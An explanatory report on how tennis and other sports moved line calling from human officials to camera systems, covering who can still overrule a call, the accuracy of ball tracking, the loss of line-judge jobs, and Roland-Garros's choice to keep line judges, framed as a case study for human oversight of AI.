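# How Institutions Removed Humans from Automated Officiating, and What It Suggests for AI Oversight

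## What automated officiating is and who the last human is

Automated officiating is the use of a machine's measurements to make, or help make, a decision under the rules. In tennis, cameras and software work out whether a ball landed out. In swimming, touchpads register who reached the wall first, and in football, tracking software compares an attacker's position with the defenders' to detect offside. Stock exchanges do something similar with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. People used to make all these decisions. The institutions in charge have since handed different parts of the work to machines, and some have refused to hand over the final decision. Their choices are relevant to human oversight of AI, in which people check, approve or stop what an AI system does, because those who design this oversight must also decide who can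 still change a decision, and when.

Tennis shows most clearly how the work is divided. A chair umpire runs the match from beside the net, while line judges ("line umpires" in the rulebooks) call balls out. The sport's world governing body, the ITF (2025), recognises two kinds of electronic system. In a challenge system, line judges make the first call and a player may request an electronic review, whose result is final. In electronic line calling, cameras and software replace the line judges and call balls out during play.

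### Five steps in a decision

Any officiating decision has five steps: measuring, classifying, announcing, reviewing and falling back. A machine may do one of them or nearly all.

Measuring establishes what happened. This is hard with a tennis ball, which touches the court for less than a hundredth of a second, flattens as it lands, and slides or rolls before it leaves, according to the ELC Authorisation Body's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026). Tennis's governing bodies test line-calling equipment against this standard.

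Classifying means applying a rule to the measurement. Under Rule 12, reproduced in Tennis Australia's *Playing Tennis*, a ball that touches a line counts as touching the court inside that line, so an overlap of one millimetre makes it good. The call also depends on which lines apply. A serve must land in a particular box, and *Working with Electronic Line Calling* (2024), a guide from the LTA, the British governing body, describes a system in which a human operator selects that box. If the operator selects the wrong one, the call can be wrong even when the measurement is perfect.

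The third step is announcing the call to the players. Top-level electronic line calling does this with an audible signal about 0.15 seconds after the bounce, roughly as fast as a line judge. If the sound fails on court, the chair umpire reads the result from a light and calls it aloud, so a person can do this step even when the system does the two before it.

Reviewing is any check on the call before it becomes final, such as an overrule by the chair umpire or a player's challenge.

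Falling back covers cases where no person or machine has given a usable answer. Human officiating needs this too. Under the men's tour rules in ATP (2024), players normally replay the point if a line judge's view is blocked and the chair umpire cannot decide either. In a challenge system, the original call stands if the machine cannot produce a result. A breakdown of electronic line calling is more disruptive. The ITF requires the match to stop, and if the system will not be back soon, the tournament supervisor chooses among options that include moving to another court, bringing in any available line judges, and having the chair umpire call every line.

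### The last human

The last human is the last person able to change a particular decision before it takes effect. An engineer who adjusts the software in March may affect thousands of calls in July, but is not the last human for any of them because they cannot alter a call as it happens. Someone who is present but cannot change the result does not qualify either.

Several people are involved in an automated decision but don't have that power. An operator starts the tracking, and an umpire with an earpiece may announce a computer's result. When the men's tour decided to drop its line judges, TSN's *Electronic line calls at all ATP men's tennis events by 2025* noted that a chair umpire would still oversee each match. But the chair's power to overrule applies to line judges, and electronic line calling removes them. A player with a challenge remaining is a less obvious case, because the player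 can trigger a review but has no control over its result.

Institutions have put the last human in different places, and some decisions have no last human. Baseball-Reference's *Robot umpire* describes trials, which reached the low minor leagues in 2021, in which an automated ball-strike system (ABS) decided whether each pitch had passed through the strike zone and the plate umpire relayed the result. Major League Baseball adopted a more limited version for its 2026 season, in which the umpire calls the pitch and players can appeal to the machine (*Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System*, 2026). ATP's *Personnel* (2025), the staffing chapter of the men's tennis tour's 2026 rulebook, still requires at least three, five or seven line judges at matches on the lower-tier Challenger Tour, depending on the event and the round.

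| Arrangement | Example | Last human |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Challenger Tour tennis match with line judges and no electronic review | Chair umpire |
| Human first, machine review on request | Major League Baseball's ABS challenges, 2026 | Plate umpire if nobody appeals; nobody once the machine has answered |
| Machine proposes, human confirms | Semi-automated offside in football | The official who confirms |
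| Machine decides, human announces | ABS trials in minor-league baseball | Nobody, on an ordinary pitch |
| Machine decides and announces | Electronic line calling on the ATP Tour, 2025 | Nobody, once the system has called "out" |

Each arrangement describes how a particular decision is made, so a single match can include several arrangements. If electronic line calling breaks down in the second set and the supervisor tells the chair umpire to call all the lines, line calling moves from the last row of the table to the first.

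### One ball at three dates

Take a ball that lands 5 mm beyond the baseline on a hard court, a gap narrower than a pencil.

In 2005 a line judge had to call it by eye. Suppose the line judge let it go as good. The chair umpire could overrule, but only under a strict test, which the ITF still applies wherever line judges work. The mistake has to be clear, and the overrule has to come almost at the same moment. To reverse a ball that the line judge took as good, the chair must have seen a space between the ball and the line, and the ITF instructs chair umpires never to overrule a close call. A protest from the player makes no difference, since neither official may change a call in response to one. On paper, then, the chair umpire was the last human. With a gap of 5 mm the line judge's eyes nearly always settled the matter. (On clay the chair could have climbed down and inspected the mark.)

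By 2010 the large tournaments had challenge systems on their main courts. The line judge makes the same mistake, but this time the opponent challenges. A review official, who sits in a booth with the system's operators, confirms which bounce the player means. The system displays its picture of the mark and the word "out", and the call is reversed. The ITF's current rules describe the outcome of the review as the chair umpire's final decision, but neither the chair nor anyone else can change it. The chair can still refuse a request for review that is late or unreasonable. Players are usually limited to three unsuccessful challenges in a set, with one more in a tie-break. Calls that nobody challenged were still decided as they had been in 2005.

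Live electronic line calling replaced line judges across the men's tour and at Wimbledon in 2025. ATP (2023) had announced the tour's change two years earlier, and *Wimbledon embraces live electronic line calling* (ATP, 2024) reported Wimbledon's own decision the following year. When the system calls a ball "out", the point is over. The player may ask for a review of a shot that ended the point, but the images reviewed come from the same system that made the call.

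A missed call works differently. A good ball gets no announcement, so if the system fails to register a ball that landed out, everyone on court hears what they would have heard had it been in. This is a silent failure, meaning a fault that produces no output and no warning. As of 2025, a human can still correct a missed call if somebody notices it in time. The review official can press a "Stop-Stop" button during the rally, and the late call counts if the official confirms that the system was working correctly and affirms the "out" before the server begins the next point. The ATP adopted a rule of this kind in August 2024 after missed calls in Montreal and Cincinnati (Open Court, 2024). The chair umpire may also step in when no call comes. But the chair can see a ball 5 mm out no better than in 2005, and the review official has to rely on the replay.

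At this distance the machine's answer is not certain either. To test a system, the ELC Authorisation Body films bounces with calibrated high-speed cameras and measures them to the nearest millimetre. These measurements are the ground truth against which it judges the system's calls. A system in the top class must correctly call every test ball that lands within 100 mm of the line's outer edge, with a tolerance of 5 mm. Calling a ball good when it was 4 mm out would therefore not count as a failure, and the ball in this example lies exactly on the boundary.

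### Questions of fact and questions of judgement

The example concerns a question of fact, which the ITF defines as one about "what actually occurred during a specific instance". Tennis officials distinguish this from a question of law, which is about how the rules apply once the facts are known. A player may appeal to the supervisor on a question of law but never on a question of fact, and the supervisor must accept the facts as the chair umpire states them.

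A different contrast, between fact and judgement, matters more for automation. A camera can measure where the ball landed, which is a fact, but whether a player interfered with an opponent is a judgement. Under Rule 26, in the text that Tennis Australia reproduces, a player wins the point if a deliberate act by the opponent hindered him or her in playing it. Someone has to decide whether the act made a difference and whether the opponent meant it, and neither can be determined from a record of where both players stood. The chair umpire called hindrances when there was a full crew of line judges, and no machine took over that job when the line judges left.

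Humans still decide some questions of fact, however. The ATP rules assign the chair umpire to call whether a ball bounced twice before a player reached it and whether a player touched the net. In the system that the LTA describes, a human also calls foot faults, in which a server steps on or over the baseline too early. The review official watches the server's feet on a screen and presses a button on seeing a fault. The button triggers an audible call on court, which seems to spectators like any other automated call. Here the human decides and the machine announces, the reverse of the baseball trials.

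Rule-makers can also turn a question of judgment into a question of fact. Major League Baseball's explainer still refers to the "strike-zone judgments" of its umpires. But once a league defines the zone by exact measurements and tracks the ball, whether a pitch passed through it is a question of fact, like where a serve lands. No comparable definition of deliberate hindrance is in sight.

### The people around a "fully automated" system

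Electronic line calling still needs people after the last human is removed from the call itself. Technicians install and calibrate the cameras. Operators have to start the tracking before every serve, and the LTA warns that a quick underarm serve can catch them unprepared. The ATP makes electronic line calling compulsory at all its main-tour events and hires a review official, in addition to the chair umpires, for each tournament that uses an electronic system. Candidates for that job must already have worked as international chair umpires, according to Tennis New Zealand's *Review Official*. The ITF requires match assistants on court wherever electronic line calling replaces line judges, to help the chair umpire with other tasks.

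Much of this work is checking and repair. The review official runs a test review during the players' warm-up and confirms with the operators that everything works before the first point. For an accuracy check at a tournament, the vendor's crew takes ten shots at each of three or more places on the court, and the review official compares the system's readings with high-speed film. A top-class system needs a back-up that can restore the service within five minutes. The ELC Authorisation Body still allows up to one missed or incorrect call per 12 hours of operation. During the tournament, the review official keeps a log of faults, including wrong service boxes, lost sound and points that went to the wrong player.

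These people can affect a call without having authority over it. An operator who selects the wrong service box can cause a good serve to be called out, but may not reverse a call because it looked wrong from the booth. The review official comes closest to being a last human, because they have sole charge of foot faults and can stop a rally over a missed call. But once the system has called a ball out and the replay confirms it, neither the review official nor the chair umpire can overrule the call.

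## Tennis tours: why they removed line judges

The bodies that removed line judges from professional tennis said they did so mainly because electronic line calling is more accurate than people and treats players the same on every court. Players added that it spared them from having to decide whether to challenge a call. Over about two decades, the sport went from using the technology to check line judges to using it to replace them.

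### From a bad overrule to player challenges

In 2004 Serena Williams lost a US Open quarter-final to Jennifer Capriati, 2–6, 6–4, 6–4. In the first game of the deciding set, Williams hit a backhand that landed an inch or so inside the line, according to CBS News. The line judge judged it in, but the chair umpire, Mariana Alves, overruled from the opposite side of the court and gave Capriati the point. Los Angeles Times' *As the Lines Get Blurred, Capriati Upsets Serena* counted four critical calls against Williams in that set, and television replays showed she should have won all four points. The tournament referee admitted that the overrule was wrong and gave Alves no more matches at the event. Alves also apologised to Williams, according to *Full US Open Match Video* (Ellenport, 2020), a retrospective for the United States Tennis Association (USTA), which runs the tournament.

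In the most notorious of these cases, the line judge made the correct call, but the chair umpire, who had the final say, overruled it. Television viewers could see the mistake within seconds, while the officials on court had no way to use the footage.

According to the ITF's *Line Calling* (2021), the ITF, the ATP and the women's tour, the WTA, wrote a protocol for testing line-calling machines in November 2003. They tried the first candidate, Auto-Ref, during the US Open's qualifying rounds in August 2004, shortly before Williams played Capriati. A system had to pass a laboratory test, then a "shadow" test at a tournament where officials ignored its calls, then a live test in which they used them.

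Hawk-Eye, which tracks the ball with cameras, was tested in a laboratory that December. An air cannon and a wheeled launcher fired balls at the lines at up to 125 mph, and high-speed film showed where they actually landed. The ITF approved Hawk-Eye for reviewing officials' calls in October 2005. The Hopman Cup, a mixed team event, first used it officially in January 2006, and the US Open became the first of the four Grand Slam tournaments to use it later that year.

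Tennis kept its line judges and let players appeal calls to the machine. *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) explains this as an attempt to avoid changing the traditional game too much or interrupting it too often. A review took 20 to 30 seconds.

### What challenges left uncorrected

The same economists collected umpires' record sheets from 35 men's tournaments played between 2006 and 2008. In their main sample of 2,008 challenges, 38% succeeded. In Michigan Public's *At the U.S. Open, line judges are out. Automated calls are in* (2022), Sean Cary, who oversaw officiating for the USTA, said line judges had been right on about 75% of challenged calls, which implies that about a quarter of challenges succeeded.

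Both figures cover only the calls that players doubted enough to challenge, so neither is an error rate for line judges. In the matches that Abramitzky and colleagues analysed, players challenged fewer than 3% of points, so successful challenges corrected about 1% of points. Line judges were good at the job. Mather's *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008) estimated from challenge data that players and line judges both judged where a ball bounced with an uncertainty of less than 40 mm, and found that line judges were more reliable than players.

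The number of wrong calls that went unchallenged is unknown. Most of the tournaments in the sample allowed a player two unsuccessful challenges per set, and 11% of all challenges left the player with none. The player then had to accept any mistake until the next set or a tie-break. The economists estimate that challenging raised a player's chance of winning a match by 1.55 percentage points, 97% of what a perfect strategy would have achieved under the same limit. The estimate therefore does not measure how much the limit itself hurt players.

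Officials were also more likely to call a good ball out than to miss one that was out, according to a study of 57 matches from Wimbledon in 2007 described in NBC Los Angeles' *Scientific Study Advises Tennis Players to Protest More “Out” Calls*. The researchers attributed this to a bias in how people perceive moving objects, which officials probably could not correct by trying harder.

Access to electronic challenges also depended on the court. The US Open offered them on only seven courts in 2017 and extended them to every match the following year. The tournament director, David Brewer, told New York Tennis Magazine that conditions on Court 15 and in the main stadium should be "as close to identical as possible" (*U.S. Open to Have Electronic Line-Calling for All Matches*, 2018). Wimbledon still had the equipment on only six courts in 2021, so players on the other courts could not use it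 to overturn a mistaken call.

This was a strong argument for putting cameras on every court but a weaker one for removing line judges, since the US Open had cameras on all its courts from 2018 and still kept its line judges. The better argument for removal was that the sport already treated the machine's call as final whenever a player challenged. Once every court had the cameras, it was hard to justify withholding that call until a player asked for it. In 2021, the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ reported Naomi Osaka telling reporters that live calling "saves me the trouble of attempting to challenge".

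### Milan in 2017 and the pandemic tournaments

The ATP first removed line judges at the 2017 Next Gen ATP Finals in Milan, a new event for young players. The chair umpire was the only match official on court, according to iSportConnect's *‘Hawk-Eye Live’ set to launch at Next Gen ATP Finals* (2017). The system's "out" calls were final, and screens around the stadium showed the close ones. Hawk-Eye had spent 18 months developing and testing the live version with the ATP. Gayle David Bradshaw, the ATP's head of rules, said players "deserve the very best and most accurate officiating we can offer". Herman (2017) reported in the Reuters article *Electronic calls to replace line judges at Next Gen Finals* that line judges now faced an uncertain future.

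For the next few years each ATP tournament could choose whether to use the system, and the ATP says wide adoption came only with COVID-19. Hawk-Eye Live completed the ITF's evaluation in June 2020. That August the US Open and the Cincinnati tournament, which had moved to the same site in New York, needed to keep people off the grounds. According to Tennis Majors' *US Open to cut nearly all line judges in favor of Hawk-Eye*, the ATP also had clearance to use the system at all its remaining events that year.

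Published dates for the US Open's full switch to electronic line calling differ. BBC's *Wimbledon brings in electronic line calling for 2025* gives 2022, but FOX 5 NY's *Technology replaces line judges at U.S. Open; Djokovic approves* (2021) reported an announcement that covered every competition court for 2021. The courts switched in the following order.

| US Open | Who called the lines |
|---|---|
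| 2017 | Line judges everywhere, with challenges on seven courts |
| From 2018 | Line judges everywhere, with challenges on every court |
| 2020 | Electronic line calling on 15 courts; line judges and challenges in Arthur Ashe and Louis Armstrong stadiums |
| From 2021 | Electronic line calling on every court |

In 2020, Novak Djokovic hit a ball away in frustration at Arthur Ashe Stadium and struck a line judge in the throat. The referee disqualified him. Djokovic later argued that tennis no longer needed line judges, a view he said he had held for years.

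The best public error count comes from the first week of that tournament. *Automated judging has changed US Open* (2020), a repost of a New York Times report, gives 14 errors in 225,000 calls, or about one in 16,000, citing James Japhet, who ran Hawk-Eye's North American business. Japhet called this "a larger number than we hoped for".

But most of those 225,000 calls were easy. Tennishead's *Novak Djokovic states there is “no reason to keep line umpires”* reported more than 300,000 calls over the two New York tournaments, of which nearly 12,000 were close. If the same share was close in the first week, there were 14 errors for about 9,000 close calls, or one in 640. Even that rate may mislead, because the system could also fail on easy calls. It called a Venus Williams serve out that was clearly in, and technicians in the booth quickly corrected it. The error count also came from the supplier,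 and it cannot be compared with the 38% of challenges that succeeded.

In February 2021 the Australian Open became the first Grand Slam tournament to use electronic line calling on all its courts. It presented the change as a COVID-19 measure to reduce the number of people on site, and used recorded voices of firefighters, pandemic workers and other emergency staff for the calls. The WTA also supported automated calling to limit personnel during the pandemic. Wimbledon, however, told Addicott in *Wimbledon Says No To Replacing Line Umpires With Hawk-Eye* that line umpires remained important and that it had "no plans to switch".

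Organisers kept the cameras after the health reason for them no longer applied. By 2022 Cary was defending them on accuracy and fairness, and said it would be "very difficult for us to move backwards now". The pandemic had let organisers test the cameras on a much larger scale than the single small event in Milan.

### The ATP and Wimbledon decisions

In April 2023 the ATP announced that every tournament on its main tour would use electronic line calling from 2025, in qualifying as well as the main draw. Its chairman, Andrea Gaudenzi, said, "Our sport deserves the most accurate form of officiating". According to the ATP, its extensive research found that people involved in tennis, including fans, ranked accuracy and consistency as the most important qualities in a line-calling system. The announcement included no figures from this research and no error rates. Suppliers had approval for hard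 courts and grass, but the ATP committed to using the technology on clay while testing there was still under way.

The WTA told reporters that week that it was "very interested" but had made no decision. It later adopted electronic line calling tournament by tournament. *Credit One Charleston Open becomes first clay tournament to use ELC Live* announced that Charleston would use the system in 2025, followed by Madrid and Rome, and gave the same reasons, accuracy and consistency.

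The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, reversed its position in October 2024 and decided to remove its line judges. It had tested live electronic line calling during that summer's Championships and judged the technology "sufficiently robust". Its chief executive, Sally Bolton, spoke of "seeking maximum accuracy in our officiating" and a long period of consultation, but did not name the people consulted or publish the test results. The decision covered every match court and the separate qualifying site, which had never had electronic line calling of any kind.

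Bolton's other argument was that players would have the same conditions at Wimbledon as at other events on tour. That argument gets stronger as more tournaments switch, regardless of how good the technology is. The BBC said that the ATP had forced Wimbledon to change. The Grand Slams do not have to follow ATP policy, as TSN noted in 2023, but if Wimbledon had kept its line judges in 2025, men who had played under electronic calls all season would have had to go back to human ones. The French Open accepted that inconsistency and kept its line judges, largely because a ball leaves a mark on clay.

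### Money, sponsors and data

Bolton said that removing line judges was "not a money-saving exercise" (Crowley, 2025, *Wimbledon's AI judges receive mixed reviews from players and fans*). The BBC thought it would save money, though tournaments would need review officials.

A rough calculation makes Bolton's denial plausible. The best line judges at Wimbledon could earn up to £200 a day plus expenses. If all 300 had earned that for 14 days, their fees would have totalled £840,000, a little over $1 million. Scientific American's *Working Knowledge* gave an early price for the challenge system of $40,000 to $50,000 per court per week. At that rate, 18 courts for two weeks would cost between $1.4 million and $1.8 million. That price is old and applies to a different service, and Hawk-Eye would not tell Addicott what it charged in 2021.

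Sponsorship gave tournaments reasons both to keep line judges and to remove them. In 2020 the US Open kept line judges on its show courts because of obligations to the companies whose brands appeared on their uniforms, according to Tennishead's *Australian Open to remove line-judges this year*. Two years later Cary told NPR that, with nine fewer people on court, the tournament offered broadcasters and sponsors a "much cleaner court". Hawk-Eye had also discussed replacing the word "out" with a shouted sponsor's name, though nobody seems to have pursued the idea.

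The ATP was open about its interest in data. Cameras on every court would track the ball and both players throughout the tour, and the ATP planned to use the results for performance analysis, new statistics and "future commercialisation opportunities". Electronic line calling therefore offered the ATP something that better human line judging could not have provided, though this doesn't prove that data sales drove the decision.

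### Objections from players and spectators

Most players supported the change, and their early complaints were often about sound. Bruno Soares, who won the 2020 US Open men's doubles and called himself "a big fan" of the system, told Tennishead that a single large speaker made it hard to know whether a call came from the next court. In another doubles match that year, an "out" call sounded on a serve that was plainly good. Play went on, the server's team won the point, and the officials refused to replay it. Dominic Inglot, who lost the point, did not dispute that the serve was in, but complained that the false call had interrupted the rally. At Wimbledon in 2025, Yuan Yue said the calls were too quiet to hear. The US Open has since added red lights on the net posts to signal calls, but only the two largest stadiums had them in their first year (Dickson, 2026, *US Open's new red-light system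 enhances service fault and out calls*).

Others missed the line judges and the arguments over calls. Karen Khachanov said in RNZ's *I prefer line umpires, says Khachanov, after another Wimbledon error* (2025) that without line judges the courts felt too big and players felt lonely. A spectator told Reuters that challenging a call was part of the mental side of the game. Jamie Murray did not miss the drama: "The ball's in or it's out, next point, move on." Errors at Wimbledon in 2025 revived doubts about the technology. Aryna Sabalenka had questioned some of its calls that spring, but she still told KEYT that she was "probably leaning towards" it.

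### The effect on line judges

The US Open normally employed about 350 line judges but called up only 74 in 2020. Michigan Public reported an eventual loss of about 250 jobs. Wimbledon went from about 300 line judges to 80 "match assistants" in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Wimbledon's human touch yields to electronic eyes* (2025). The Association of British Tennis Officials said the new role partly offset the lost working days. Its chair, Malgorzata Grzyb, spoke of "a bit of sadness" but thought the change was inevitable.

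Match assistants do different work from line judges. In the All England Club's *Meet the match assistants* (2025), Patricia Baillie-Lane, who had called lines at three Wimbledon singles finals, lists opening and changing the balls, measuring the net and escorting players to the toilet. She enjoyed the lighter pressure and said of the team, "There are just fewer of us." Assistants must also call lines if the system fails, according to eNCA's *Line judges missed at Wimbledon as AI takes their jobs*. But each court has only two assistants, too few to watch every line, and they no longer practise calling lines at Wimbledon.

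The more lasting objection is that removing line judges makes it harder to recruit officials. Line judging was never a full-time job at Wimbledon, but the chance to work there drew people into officiating, and most British chair umpires began as line judges. Richard Ings, a former top umpire who later ran officiating for the ATP, told Addicott that a "critical and necessary step" in an official's career had gone. In KEYT's report, a former Wimbledon line judge named Eyre asked why a 15-year-old club player would now take up officiating. Grzyb replied that future chair umpires could train for the chair directly and get there sooner. Ings partly agreed, since chair umpires who no longer supervise line judges have less need of line-judging skills. Direct training works for tournaments with electronic line calling, but it does little for smaller ones that still need line judges.

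Some of those smaller tournaments are now automating too. The USTA (2026) announced in April that all its hard-court events on the ITF World Tennis Tour, the level where many professionals start, would use electronic line calling for the next five years. These events are 67 of the 133 tournaments on its professional circuit this year. The USTA's investment arm made its first investment in the supplier, PlayReplay, so the governing body also has a financial interest in the product. Two months before the announcement, *PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system gets real-time silver status* (ITF, 2026) confirmed that the system met the middle of the ITF's three standards on hard courts. Ings predicted in 2021 that cheaper technology would eventually take line judges' jobs at lower levels, so falling prices may be a reason for the change, in addition to any shortage of officials.

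Some lower-ranked players want electronic line calling to spread faster. In June 2026 Sumit Nagal, India's top singles player, complained about a call at a Challenger tournament in Poznan, where the chair umpire had refused to climb down and inspect a mark on the clay. *Sumit Nagal Slams Umpiring, Urges ATP to Use Tech* (2026) quotes him asking why players pay fines for their mistakes and chair umpires do not. He urged the ATP and the ITF to bring the technology to Challenger matches.

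## Roland-Garros: why it keeps line judges, and how accurate ball tracking is

The French Open, which the French Tennis Federation (FFT) stages at Roland-Garros in Paris, is now the only Grand Slam tournament with line judges. Its organisers have an argument that the other three lacked, because a ball leaves a mark on clay that an official can inspect.

A line judge makes the first call, and the chair umpire inspects the ball's mark in the clay if a player asks, according to Sky Sports' *French Open will retain human line judges for 2026* (2025). Officials can study the mark for several seconds, whereas on a hard court they have to rely on a glimpse of the bounce. The record of line judges on other surfaces therefore probably understates how well officials can do at Roland-Garros.

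WTA's *Still seeing it, still calling it* (2025) describes a case in which the procedure worked. In the final set of a fourth-round match in 2025, Elena Rybakina was serving to Iga Swiatek at 4–4, facing a break point, when a line judge called her second serve out. The chair umpire, Kader Nouni, was unsure of the call, so he climbed down to check and found that the ball had clipped the line. Rybakina won the game, but Swiatek won the match.

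The FFT also wants to protect its officials. The 2025 tournament had 404 officials, 284 of them from France. Tennis Temple reported that the federation picks its officials from about 30,000 who work in French clubs and leagues throughout the year. The federation's president, Gilles Moretton, called this an "officiating pyramid" and wanted to keep line judges "as long as possible". But he also said that the players were "driving the train", and that the FFT would have to reconsider if they unanimously refused to play without electronic line calling.

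Keeping line judges addresses the recruitment problem that British officials raised when Wimbledon dropped them. The organisers also believe that the human eye is still more reliable than electronic systems on clay, according to AFP's *Roland Garros to keep line judges for 2026 tournament* (2025). The recruitment benefit doesn't support that claim, because it would exist even if line judges were less accurate than cameras.

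### The Ruud call and the 2027 decision

In the fourth round in 2026, Casper Ruud had a set point against João Fonseca at 8–7 in the second-set tie-break. Fonseca hit a forehand down the line. The chair umpire inspected the mark and ruled the ball in, but electronic tracking on television showed it out. Fonseca won the set and then the match. Tennis Majors' *The machine is not 100% reliable* (2026) says the umpire overruled an "out" call, while the Associated Press' *French Open chief Mauresmo backs human judgment after Ruud controversy* (2026) mentions only a spectator who shouted that the ball was out.

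The tournament director, Amélie Mauresmo, defended the line judges the next day. She said the clay tournaments earlier that spring had shown electronic calling to be "not 100% reliable". She also said Ruud had not seemed shocked by the decision. Ruud called the ball "marginal" and the outcome unfortunate.

This was a weak defence. No method of calling lines is completely reliable, so the tournament needs to know which one makes fewer mistakes on clay. When reporters asked Mauresmo whether the technology was less reliable than the human eye, she replied, "I don't have an answer to that either." Ruud's reaction is not evidence of where the ball landed. Tracking has a margin of error, so the television picture does not prove the umpire wrong.

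Mauresmo promised a review at the end of June and told reporters, "As for 2027, we'll see." The FFT decided its 2026 policy at a committee meeting on 26 September 2025, according to Last Word on Sports' *French Open Confirms Human Line Judges for 2026* (2025). As of early December 2026, no decision on 2027 appears to be public.

### Disputed marks under electronic calling

The men's tour has required electronic line calling on clay since 2025, and the women's tour uses it at several clay events. The ball's mark in the clay no longer counts once the system has made a call, but both players can still see it.

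At Madrid in 2025, Alexander Zverev thought a shot by Alejandro Davidovich Fokina was out, but the system treated it as good, and Zverev photographed the mark. Madison Keys said it was awkward to be "staring at a mark that's clearly out" while the screen showed the ball touching the line. In another Madrid match, Zheng Qinwen hit an apparent ace and the system made no call. The chair umpire, Pierre Bacchi, studied the mark and called the serve out, and Zheng lost the game as a result. The system may have measured the serve as good, or it may have failed without alerting anyone.

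When Aryna Sabalenka took the best-known photograph of that spring, she may have been disputing a human's call. In Stuttgart, she borrowed a phone from her team to photograph the mark of her own volley and received a code violation for unsportsmanlike conduct. WTA attributes the original "out" call to the electronic system, but Sky Sports describes a dispute over an umpire's call. Sky's version fits better with her later comment that she trusted Hawk-Eye more than most umpires.

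Most players seem to prefer electronic calling despite these disputes. Coco Gauff said that "if we have the technology we should use it", and Mirra Andreeva found it easier to concentrate when there was no point in arguing. Mauresmo said the tournament had received no real feedback asking for electronic calling. But Tennis Majors understood that players would push for the same system at every tournament and want the umpire to be able to overrule it when a mark plainly contradicted the call.

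### How cameras produce a call

Much of what outsiders know about how Hawk-Eye works comes from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two researchers at Cardiff University. The company gave them little information, so they relied on its patent application, its website and press reports for *You cannot be serious!* (2008).

Several cameras film the ball from different angles. The patent application specifies six, though some may not have a usable view at a given moment. In each frame, software picks out the pixels that show the ball. One camera can show only that the ball is somewhere along a straight line from the lens. A second camera provides another line, and the ball's position in three dimensions is where the two cross, a method called triangulation.

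Repeating this for every frame gives a series of positions with gaps between them. According to a 2004 press report, Hawk-Eye's cameras recorded 120 frames per second. At that rate a 150 mph serve travels about 56 cm between frames, and the whole bounce can happen in the gap. Faster cameras can only shrink the gap, so the software fits a smooth path through the positions and calculates where that path meets the court. Some systems may also use the ball's path after the bounce, and the governing bodies ask each vendor on their application form whether its system does.

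The software then has to estimate the contact area, because a ball flattens and skids as it lands. It compares the edge of that area with the position of the line in a computer model of the court. The Hawk-Eye replay that spectators see is drawn from this model, so it shows the calculated bounce rather than footage of the actual one.

### Why a mark and a tracked bounce disagree

Marks are also imperfect evidence. According to the ELC Authorisation Body, the grains of clay that a ball hits can push neighbouring grains aside, so the mark may be larger than the area of contact. A ball that just missed the line can therefore leave a mark that touches the line. This might explain the Ruud call, in which the umpire judged from the mark that the ball was in, but the tracking showed it was out.

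The spreading of marks does not explain Zverev's and Keys's complaints. Spreading makes a ball more likely to look in, but they saw marks that looked out when the screen showed the ball in. The tracking may have been wrong, the mark may have been incomplete, or the player may have been looking at the mark of a different shot.

On hard courts, the mark can be too small because the ball may touch the ground before it presses hard enough to leave a trace. This may explain a dispute in Dubai in 2007. Mikhail Youzhny was one point from winning the first set against Rafael Nadal when he challenged an "out" call on his own shot, and Hawk-Eye showed that the ball had touched the line. Nadal pointed to a mark that was entirely outside the line. The chair umpire agreed with him, and even Youzhny thought the ball had looked out. All three may have been right that the mark was out, even though the ball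 had touched the line.

Clay poses another problem for cameras because wind, watering and play move its loose top layer. When the ball arrives at a shallow angle, even a small change in the surface's height can noticeably shift the calculated bounce. The governing bodies' accuracy checks normally use shots that come down at 15 to 20 degrees. At 15 degrees, a ball travels 3.7 mm forward for every millimetre it drops (1 ÷ tan 15°), and at 20 degrees it travels 2.7 mm. So if the surface is 1 mm lower than the computer model assumes, a system that relies only on the incoming path will place the bounce about 3 or 4 mm short. A system that also tracks the ball after the bounce could correct some of this error. Mauresmo's concern about a changing surface is therefore physically plausible, although she gave no measurements.

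When the governing bodies test a system, they treat high-speed film as the ground truth, rather than the mark the ball leaves. Under the ITF's 2020 procedures, testers used marks only to help them choose which bounces to analyse.

### What an average error of 3.6 mm means

When Collins and Evans were writing, Hawk-Eye's website gave the system's average error in locating a tennis ball as 3.6 mm. The company did not publish how widely the errors varied or which kinds of shot produced the largest ones. Working out how often the system gets a close call wrong therefore requires an assumption about how its errors are distributed.

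Collins and Evans assumed that the errors followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), with no overall tendency towards "in" or "out". The standard deviation of a normal distribution is about 1.25 times its average error, so an average error of 3.6 mm gives a standard deviation of 3.6 × 1.25 = 4.5 mm. On this assumption, one error in 20 would be larger than about 9 mm.

Now take a ball that lands 2 mm out. The system will wrongly call it in if it places the ball more than 2 mm too far towards the court. That distance is 2 ÷ 4.5 = 0.44 standard deviations, and 33% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. So the system would get this ball wrong about one time in three. The same method gives the chances at other distances:

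| True distance out | Chance that the system calls the ball in |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 41% |
| 2 mm | 33% |
| 5 mm | 13% |
| 10 mm | 1.3% |

The exact shape of the error distribution matters little at 2 mm. If every error up to 7.2 mm were equally likely, the average would still be 3.6 mm and the chance of a wrong call would be 36%. The shape matters much more at 10 mm, where the same assumption would mean no wrong calls. The chance also depends on what "average error" means. If 3.6 mm is the average distance in any direction along the ground, the error measured straight across the line is smaller, and the chance of a wrong call at 2 mm falls to 24%.

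In the 2007 Wimbledon final against Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal challenged an "out" call that was even closer. Hawk-Eye showed that the ball had caught the baseline by 1 mm, and Federer asked the umpire to turn the machine off. If balls are equally likely to land anywhere within a centimetre or two of the line's edge, a ball that the system places 1 mm in has a 41% chance of being out. The system's answer was still more likely right than wrong, but the replay did not show how uncertain it was.

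Collins and Evans also suspected that errors were largest in the ball's direction of travel, which would make baselines and service lines harder to call than sidelines. The ELC Authorisation Body's standards for Bronze, the cheapest class of system, are consistent with this. For balls within 25 mm of the line's edge, a Bronze system must be right 75% of the time on lines running the length of the court but only 65% on lines running across it.

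### How tennis tests these systems

A Gold system, the class intended for the main tours and Grand Slams, has to be much better than that. Besides the 5 mm tolerance on calls, the ELC Authorisation Body sets limits on how far the system's measured ball position can differ from the high-speed film: 5 mm on average for any line, and 10 mm for any single bounce. An accuracy test uses at least ten bounces at each of at least five places on the court, usually with balls fired from a cannon.

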